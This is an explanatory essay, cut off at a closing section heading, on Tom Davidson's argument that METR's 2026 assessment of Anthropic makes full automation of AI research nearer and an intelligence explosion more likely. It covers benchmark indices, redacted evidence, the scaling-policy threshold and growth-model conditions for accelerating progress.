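# Tom Davidson's argument that METR's 2026 findings make an intelligence explosion more likely, as well as closer

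## Davidson's claim and the ideas it rests on

In November 2026 the researcher Tom Davidson argued that a study by METR supports two conclusions about artificial intelligence (AI) that people easily confuse. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all the work of AI research. The second is that, once it can, AI progress is more likely to keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the company that makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Davidson considers this strong evidence for the first conclusion and moderate evidence for the second.

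In this debate, timelines are estimates of how soon AI research will be fully automated, meaning that AI can do all the work of AI researchers and engineers without them. An intelligence explosion, in Davidson's sense, happens if progress after that point is not only fast but keeps accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that works on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, according to its *About us* page. Davidson co-founded Forethought with Max Dalton, Will MacAskill and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, after working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the British government's AI Security Institute. Forethought's staff biography, *Tom Davidson*, lists reports on AI timelines and explosive growth, and a September 2026 article arguing that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion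 but not prevent one. So Davidson already took an explosion seriously before METR published its findings.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It gets most of its funding from donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. The field is small. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, is on METR's technical staff and is a research affiliate of Forethought.

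METR published its report on 5 November. Davidson posted a short reply, *Updates from METR report* (2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong on 12 November. On 18 November he published a revised and more hedged version under the same title in ForeWord, Forethought's newsletter. The revision adds an opening complaint that many people had read the recent evidence as a reason for shorter timelines and had missed that it also makes an intelligence explosion more likely. Davidson's overall verdicts are the same in both versions.

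### What goes into AI research

Most of the work is a cycle of ideas and tests. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would teach a model more. Someone writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, and compares the results. If the change helps, the team tries it on larger models, where many small-scale gains shrink or vanish. If it still helps, the team uses it in the next big training run, which produces the model that customers eventually use.

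The thinking and coding in this cycle are research labour, whether people or AI systems do them. Davidson adjusts this labour for quality, since a thousand copies of a model that pick bad experiments may add less than one good scientist. In a March 2025 paper listed in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote that AI systems were already helping researchers write code, analyse papers and generate training data. By the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, output per engineer had risen eightfold, measured in lines of code a day, and engineers were directing and reviewing much of the work instead of typing it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

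The other input is compute, or computing power, measured in operations or in chips and time. Training compute is used to train a model, and experiment compute is used to test ideas beforehand. However much labour a company hires or automates, it can still have to wait for chips to test its new ideas. Research effort is the combined measure of labour and experiment compute, the two inputs to the search for better methods.

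Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers look for "compute multipliers", which are improvements to algorithms and model designs that get more capability out of the same chips. A method that reaches a given level of capability with half the operations is a multiplier of two. Cotra measures overall capability by "effective compute", which is the training compute times this multiplier. If a company trains with ten times the compute and uses methods twice as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of twenty, but only the factor of two comes from research.

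### How to tell that progress has sped up

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and any single one wears out once models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which links a model's capability to its expected score. In its standard form the curve is

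$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these jointly from the scores it has collected, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating.

On an invented benchmark with *D* = 140 and *a* = 0.1, a model at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 170 would score 95%. The percentage gains shrink as scores approach 100%, but each step is still ten points on the index. Epoch intends the scale to be linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be as impressive high on the scale as low on it. The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

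Davidson's argument depends on how fast the best score rises. Since 2024 it had been rising by roughly 14 or 15 points a year. Acceleration means more points per year, so doubling the lower figure would give 28. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. If that relationship held, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold a year even without acceleration, at 14 points a year, and nearly fiftyfold at 28.

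METR's report uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. Davidson refers to ECI throughout his posts, but notes the difference in a footnote to the revised one. Both indices share the weaknesses of benchmarks. For example, developers can tune a model to the tests, so that its score overstates its ability.

A steeper trend may also have causes other than automated research. The trend had already steepened once before anyone attributed a doubling to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data. For the ECI, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and another, roughly two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies had changed several things over the same few months, including how they trained models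 and how much compute the models used when answering. Epoch found the acceleration in measures that rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### Early automation and an explosion are separate questions

The first conclusion is about when AI takes over the last of the research, and the second is about whether progress keeps accelerating afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index is rising 14 points a year when AI takes over, and that the takeover raises the pace to 35. If the index then gains 35 points each year, progress is much faster than before, but there has been no intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion has happened if the index gains 35 points in the first year, 60 in the second and 110 in the third, and keeps accelerating until AI reaches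 superintelligence.

How soon AI takes over AI research doesn't determine whether an intelligence explosion follows. AI could take over the research in 2028 and the pace could jump, but the remaining ideas could be harder to find and all need the same limited supply of chips. Each gain in capability would then produce just enough additional research to keep the trend line straight. Someone who expects this has short timelines but doesn't expect an explosion.

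If one part of AI research, perhaps judging which experiments deserve a large share of the chips, can't be automated until 2040, people will limit the pace of progress until then. Once that last task is automated, each improved model will find the next improvement sooner than its predecessor could have, and progress will keep accelerating. So someone can think full automation is far off and still expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion.

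The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects something closest to the early and explosive combination. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the remaining case, automation comes in 2040 or later and progress afterwards is steady. Someone who thinks both that METR has misread a temporary spurt and that research runs into limits which more labour can't remove would naturally expect this.

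These combinations call for different preparations. If automation comes in 2028 and progress is steady afterwards, there is little time to prepare but more time to adjust. An explosion in 2040 would leave more time to prepare but less to adjust.

It is easy to see how the two questions get mixed up. The full title of the post by Lifland and colleagues announces that the intelligence explosion looks set for 2027, though the post mostly forecasts when AI will be able to do the research. Cotra puts superintelligence within a year on a naive extrapolation, on the condition that the acceleration compounds, and that condition is much of what the second question is about. Meanwhile Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR's findings had moved many people towards shorter timelines, which is the half of the lesson that Davidson thinks people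 did learn. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

Early automation doesn't require compounding progress. One of the simpler forecasts by Lifland and colleagues extends the recent pace in a straight line, with no further boost from automation, and still reaches their Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2027. A reader could accept that forecast and remain undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

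### Why Davidson expects automation sooner

Davidson calls the update towards shorter timelines "strong" and the update towards an explosion "moderate". Neither post attaches a probability or a date to these words. They describe how much Davidson's opinion changed, so a reader who started with a different view could update just as much and still disagree. Davidson says the evidence for an explosion is real but not overwhelming, that the question "could still go either way", and that the AI Futures Project seems more confident. The answer depends on whether AI that improves AI can keep speeding itself up even if the supply of compute stays fixed, which is harder to infer from METR's findings than a date.

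The case for shorter timelines is simpler and has two parts. If METR's report is right, AI is already speeding up AI research much more than Davidson had realised or expected, so there is less distance left to cover. AI is also improving faster than Davidson had thought, so it covers that distance more quickly. The two effects multiply. Suppose someone had believed that full automation lay 42 ECI points away, with progress at 14 points a year. That is a wait of three years. If the true distance is 28 points, the wait falls to two years; if the distance is still 42 but the pace is 28 points a year, it falls to a year and a half. Correct both at once and one year remains. (The numbers are made up, and nobody knows at what score full automation would come.)

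A doubled pace of progress is also stronger evidence about how close an intelligence explosion is than it might seem. Cotra points out that labour is only one of several inputs, so AI must be multiplying what researchers get done by much more than two to double overall progress.

The weaker part of the argument is the inference from a speed-up to AI's skill at research. In the LessWrong version, Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than expected. Six days later, he had revised this to say that AI was causing much more of a speed-up than expected, and noted that the reason might be a bigger boost to coding, better performance at the research itself, or something else. The revised claim is safer. If most of the gain comes from faster coding, companies could see a large speed-up while people still do the hardest tasks, such as deciding what to try next, for years. Research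 won't be fully automated until AI can do the last of those tasks. The speed-up is still a reason to expect full automation sooner, because faster research also brings forward the models that might do the remaining tasks, but a late date is more plausible than the arithmetic above suggests.

Davidson is also worried about what happens without an explosion. In the first post, Davidson wrote that progress after automation would be two to three times as fast as before, even if it never accelerated further, and added that "we can't handle that". The revised post says only that progress would become much faster. On either wording, someone who accepts only Davidson's first conclusion still has plenty to worry about.

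## What METR found at Anthropic

Davidson's argument starts from METR's findings, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. How much to trust the argument therefore depends partly on how METR worked and how much of its reasoning an outsider can follow.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the report, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over that period. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which model use is measured, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

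METR called the access unprecedented. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it lists measurements from pretraining (the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (a later phase, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked). It also lists Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of the speed-up.

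Perhaps the most useful data were the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the date when most employees got access to a model can be used to place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own test scores.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

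Anthropic was preparing at the time to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). A finding of rapid progress could help the share sale and strengthen the case for a slowdown, so it matters that METR rather than Anthropic controlled the methods and the conclusions.

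Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers accelerate. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

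### How much faster progress has become

Most of the METR team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

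Some accounts simplify these findings. METR's baseline is about nineteen months long, but the Associated Press compared the current pace with that of a year earlier, and Cotra compared it with the previous twelve months. The range of 1.3 to 3 is the team's judgment about which answers would be unsurprising, based on the benchmarks and on evidence that the public can't see. That is looser than the confidence interval Mowshowitz describes.

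METR's statistical estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, close to the long-run pace of the public index. So Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken about two years at the old rate.

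The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions that turn test results into a scale, so the evidence for a large acceleration may be less solid than the interval makes it look.

The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. Nobody can measure directly how much harder one task is than another, so an index has to assume something about how difficulty is distributed. The same results count as a large improvement if the hardest tasks are assumed to lie far apart on the scale, but a small one if they are assumed to lie close together. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. More and more of AECI's benchmarks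 are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which leaves fewer hard questions to tell those models apart.

So the index alone doesn't establish a doubling. METR also based its conclusion on other evidence that Anthropic was speeding up, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted that evidence.

#### A jump or a steeper slope

The unreleased models continue the steeper climb, which makes it much harder to believe that the faster trend was just a single large gain. Going by public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Claude Mythos, the model family that replaced Claude Opus as Anthropic's largest, was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

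However, there may have been both a jump and a faster trend. When dprkay redrew the chart without the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. Davidson's argument depends on the steeper slope, because a one-time jump is little evidence of how fast later progress will be. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is still substantial, but it is 63% rather than the headline 90%.

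#### Why the figure falls to 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how well it was doing, in which case its speedup is less than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress and 1.9 is more accurate.

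If the current pace is 29 points a year and the true speed-up is 1.4, the earlier pace was about 21 points a year, not 15. This is only an illustration, since including other developers could also change the estimate of the current pace. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

There is some public evidence for such a stretch. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the public index had sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that the change was really at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress sped up by a similar factor. METR's baseline period therefore covers months in which OpenAI had already accelerated and Anthropic had not. That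 would help explain why adding other developers shrinks the ratio, and it suggests that part of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

### The guess that AI accounts for 80%

METR judged that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and the 80% figure is a subjective estimate.

There are two reasonable ways to turn it into a speed-up from AI alone. One is to share out the additional speed. A 1.9-fold pace is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would give 1.72. The other treats the causes as factors that multiply each other, which makes sense if better tools and more staff each speed up everything the other does. AI's share is then an exponent:

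$$1.9^{0.8} \approx 1.67, \qquad 1.9^{0.2} \approx 1.14, \qquad 1.67 \times 1.14 \approx 1.9$$

The choice of method makes little difference here. The uncertainty about the overall speed-up makes much more, as the same sums for METR's other figures show:

| Overall speed-up | AI alone, if shares add | AI alone, if shares multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
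| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The 1.9 in the table is an average for the whole period since October 2025, whereas the 80% applies to the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the year was probably smaller than 1.7. Its contribution at the end may have been larger if the pace was still rising.

Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, says that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure. Some details from the interviews are public. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments had never seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that with AI the staff now test many more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much AI contributed, and METR treated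 the staff's informal polls about their own productivity as very loose evidence.

This limited evidence is compatible with AI accounting for 80% of the acceleration, but also with 50%. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in experiment compute brings AI's share below half, which would put the speedup from AI alone below a factor of 1.45.

Nostalgebraist asks why the late-2025 break isn't simply the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's doubling, because the assistants weren't good enough at the time. METR can accept part of this, since it says that AI wasn't the main cause at first but became the main cause later. But OpenAI's steeper trend also lasted well beyond the initial change in methods, so the duration of Anthropic's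 faster pace isn't enough to show that AI is behind it. The evidence that persuaded METR must be mostly in the redacted material.

METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might. The current speed-up comes mainly from people getting more done with AI. This fits the more cautious wording of Davidson's revised post.

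### Training compute and possible bottlenecks

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This explanation is important to exclude because faster compute growth alone might have made Anthropic's scores rise faster.

The claim is about the rate of growth. Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing and contributed to every new model without explaining why progress sped up. METR had figures for the training compute in each part of the process, which outsiders can only estimate, so its confidence should count for a good deal here. The claim doesn't cover the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

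*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The redactions also cover details of the forecasts that METR saw. Readers can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered, how close any of them was, or how METR would have recognised one.

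This is useful support for Davidson's conclusion that an intelligence explosion is closer, because a year without a serious obstacle is a large part of the time that short timelines need. It is much weaker support for his conclusion that one is more likely. An intelligence explosion would have to continue after AI had taken over all the research, when there would be far more research labour for each chip than there is now. Limits that don't slow progress in the next twelve months could well do so then.

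### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

A doubling also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the dangers of more capable models. The policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI's automation of that research, not to compute or other inputs.

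Anthropic's August 2026 risk report placed the company just short of this. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from Anthropic's own numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought, with good reason, that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined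 a factor of 1.3.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risks become high.

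METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing, and that the argument didn't account for the possibility of substantial acceleration.

By November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the policy and METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

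Cotra is probably right if the conditions mean what they appear to mean, but the case is less clear than "about twice" suggests. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past, whereas METR used the rate over a whole nineteen-month period. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within that period, the relevant ratio is lower than 1.9. The second condition is also open to interpretation. If it requires only that AI is plausibly the main cause of a twofold acceleration, METR's estimates come very close to satisfying it. If AI alone has to supply the full factor of two, and its share is 80%, the overall speed-up would have to be 2.25 if shares are added, or about 2.4 if they are multiplied. METR's range includes such figures, but its central estimate is lower.

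However, the first condition also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet measured. Progress is already near that threshold, and METR sees no obstacle to further acceleration, so expecting the pace to stay below it would require some optimism that bottlenecks will slow progress.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can partly check the AECI result. METR published a chart that includes several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 4", and anyone can draw other trend lines through the points, as dprkay did. The late-2025 break in Anthropic's trend also appears in the ordinary Epoch index, as nostalgebraist notes, so Anthropic's internal scoring probably didn't produce the whole effect. But outsiders can't run the unreleased models, which are the ones that make a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

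Readers can check much less of the evidence about causes. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. There are no public figures for how much each stage of model training has sped up, or for how much of the gain at each stage is due to AI. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

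There are decent reasons to give that judgment weight. METR had criticised Anthropic's risk reporting before, and its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR, but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster.

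An outsider can't tell from any of this whether the figure is 80% or, say, 50%. Davidson's argument is more vulnerable to this gap than to the uncertainty about the pace, because it depends on AI being the cause. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

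## The feedback loop and the condition for accelerating progress

Davidson's case for an intelligence explosion depends on a loop with three stages. A model with a higher ECI score supplies more research labour, because it writes better code, picks better experiments or gets through the same work sooner. That labour, combined with the compute available for experiments, adds up to more research effort. More effort finds better methods, which go into a model with a higher score, and the loop starts again:

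higher ECI → more research labour → more research effort → higher ECI → …

A weak form of the loop already runs whenever Anthropic's engineers use Claude to build the next Claude. Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to speed up over time, "even holding compute fixed".

### Why a loop isn't enough

A loop of this kind can run forever without accelerating. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the previous one, even though it is twice as large. Human population growth met this condition for a long time. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, partly because more people had more ideas about how to grow food. Such acceleration eventually ends, for example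 when a system gets close to a physical limit.

Most of the framework comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth. It includes a toy model in which a fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher that writes one "paper", or unit of progress, a month. Once there are enough papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many researchers.

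Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though in reality some limit would stop it first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first case they get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. The break-even point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

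The AI Futures Project uses a similar condition in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), but focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the fastest scenarios, AI's taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Better coding matters less and less, because the compute available to run the code is still limited.

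### Why Davidson holds compute fixed

Davidson doesn't expect the supply of chips to stop growing, but whether better software would be enough without that growth matters because many sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that progress would have to wait for better chips and more factories. If software is enough, that objection fails, and the explosion could happen within months on existing computers. A software-driven explosion would also undermine many proposals for governing AI, which rely on tracking chips or on testing models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

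The assumption also separates loops that run at different speeds. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 75% for software and chip design combined, and about 90% if AI and robots also build the chips. These rough guesses date from March 2025 and exclude regulation and other human decisions to slow down. So if the answer to Davidson's question is no, an explosion is still possible, but it would need new hardware.

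### The condition in symbols

A small model makes the condition exact. Davidson's post doesn't contain it, but it is a standard type of growth model from economics. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given amount of compute. Once AI does all the research, the three stages are

$$\text{labour} \propto S^{a}$$

$$\text{effort} = \text{labour}^{\,s} \times \text{compute}^{\,1-s}$$

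$$\text{growth rate of } S \propto \text{effort}^{\,\lambda} \times S^{-b}$$

The exponent *a* measures how strongly labour responds to better software. If *a* = 1, doubling *S* doubles the labour, as it would if the company ran twice as many copies of the same AI. If *a* = 1.5, doubling *S* multiplies labour by about 2.8, perhaps because each copy is also a better researcher. The share *s* measures how much labour matters relative to experiment compute. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress at that moment, and lower if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent *b* measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

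With fixed compute, these combine into

$$\text{growth rate of } S \propto S^{\,a s \lambda - b}$$

Growth accelerates only if the strength of the loop, *a* × *s* × λ, is greater than the resistance it has to overcome, *b*.

For *s* there is a published guess. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post for an AI safety nonprofit:

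$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

Greenblatt measures the labour speed-up from AI by how much faster employees would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, to get the same benefit without it. If they worked four times as fast with the same compute, software would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall AI progress to growth in training compute. That growth would continue at its old pace, so overall progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, employees would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

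In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute both rise by some factor, progress speeds up by the same factor, which corresponds to λ = 1. But the formula describes only the pace at a given moment. Greenblatt deliberately leaves out diminishing returns, so the formula gives no value for *b*.

Suppose *s* = 0.55, λ = 1 and *b* = 0.6, where the value of *b* is invented. If *a* = 1, the exponent on *S* is 0.55 − 0.6 = −0.05, and growth slows by about 3% each time *S* doubles. If *a* = 1.5, the exponent is 0.825 − 0.6 = 0.225, and growth speeds up by about 17% per doubling. The break-even value of *a* is about 1.09.

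The answer is just as sensitive to the labour exponent *s*, for which Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, the loop slows down even with *a* = 1.5, while at 0.7 it accelerates even with *a* = 1. Someone who knew exactly how much labour each new model supplied could therefore still be wrong about whether progress accelerates if they misjudged how much experiments matter.

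Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold in labour or compute. With *a* = 1.5, labour rises thirtyfold after just over three doublings of *S*. An explosion would therefore soon go beyond the range in which there is much reason to believe that *s* stays constant.

### From index points to software

ECI scores can't be put into these equations directly. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 280 doesn't mean twice the capability of 140. *S* has to be something that can meaningfully double, such as how efficiently software uses compute.

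Suppose each doubling of *S* adds seven points to the index. (This is another invented number.) A constant growth rate of *S* then appears as a straight line on the ECI chart, and accelerating growth as a line that bends upward. If the pace just after full automation is 35 points a year, the two loops above develop like this:

| ECI points gained since full automation | Points a year if *a* = 1 | Points a year if *a* = 1.5 |
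|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 35 | 29 | 76 |
| 70 | 25 | 166 |

The weaker loop takes about two years and five months to gain the 70 points, and the stronger one takes about a year. If nothing intervened, progress in the stronger loop would become infinite after about 15 months, which is a good reason not to take the model literally that far.

The index could climb in a straight line while software accelerates, if later doublings of *S* add fewer points than earlier ones, or bend upward while software grows steadily, if later doublings add more. Part of the recent rise in ECI also comes from larger training runs rather than better software. Estimating *a* from METR's report therefore requires assumptions about how many points each doubling adds and how much of the rise is due to software.

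The equations also assume that an improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. But a company may have to train a new model first, and the largest training runs have taken months. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If methods become thirty times as efficient, it could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. The arithmetic seems plausible to me, but the company would give up some capability in each generation to get the next one sooner.

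### What the earlier estimates imply

Eth and Davidson combine all of these exponents into a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. They count a software improvement as a doubling if it is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI. With fixed compute, *r* in the model above is

$$r = \frac{a s \lambda}{b}$$

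and growth accelerates if *r* is greater than 1. In the worked example, *r* is 0.92 for the weaker loop and about 1.4 for the stronger one. A value of exactly 1 would give a constant pace, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might bring it about, by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow.

Eth and Davidson's best direct evidence in 2025 came from image recognition. Epoch AI had compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and got a central estimate of 1.4 with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised this to roughly 1 to 4, mainly because better software also lets AI do new things. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made the historical gains while their supply of compute was growing quickly.

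That last adjustment can change the conclusion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold of 1, but notes that this assumes cognitive labour alone drives progress (*s* = 1 in the model above). If experiments matter as much as Greenblatt thinks, and if researchers and experiment compute grew at the same rate in the past, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to about 0.77 once compute stopped growing. That is below the threshold, so the same data would point to a fizzle.

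The estimates are also weak because they rely on incomplete measures of research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, while counts of a company's own staff and chips miss research done elsewhere. The post finds suggestive evidence for values above 1, but the uncertainty is large enough that values below 1 are also plausible. This was roughly the state of knowledge before METR's report, so new evidence about any stage of the loop could be valuable.

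Software could still improve dramatically in a fizzle. If it doubles in the first month after full automation and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but Eth and Davidson calculate that software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If *r* were 3 instead, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, 12 days and then about a week.

### Evidence for both conclusions

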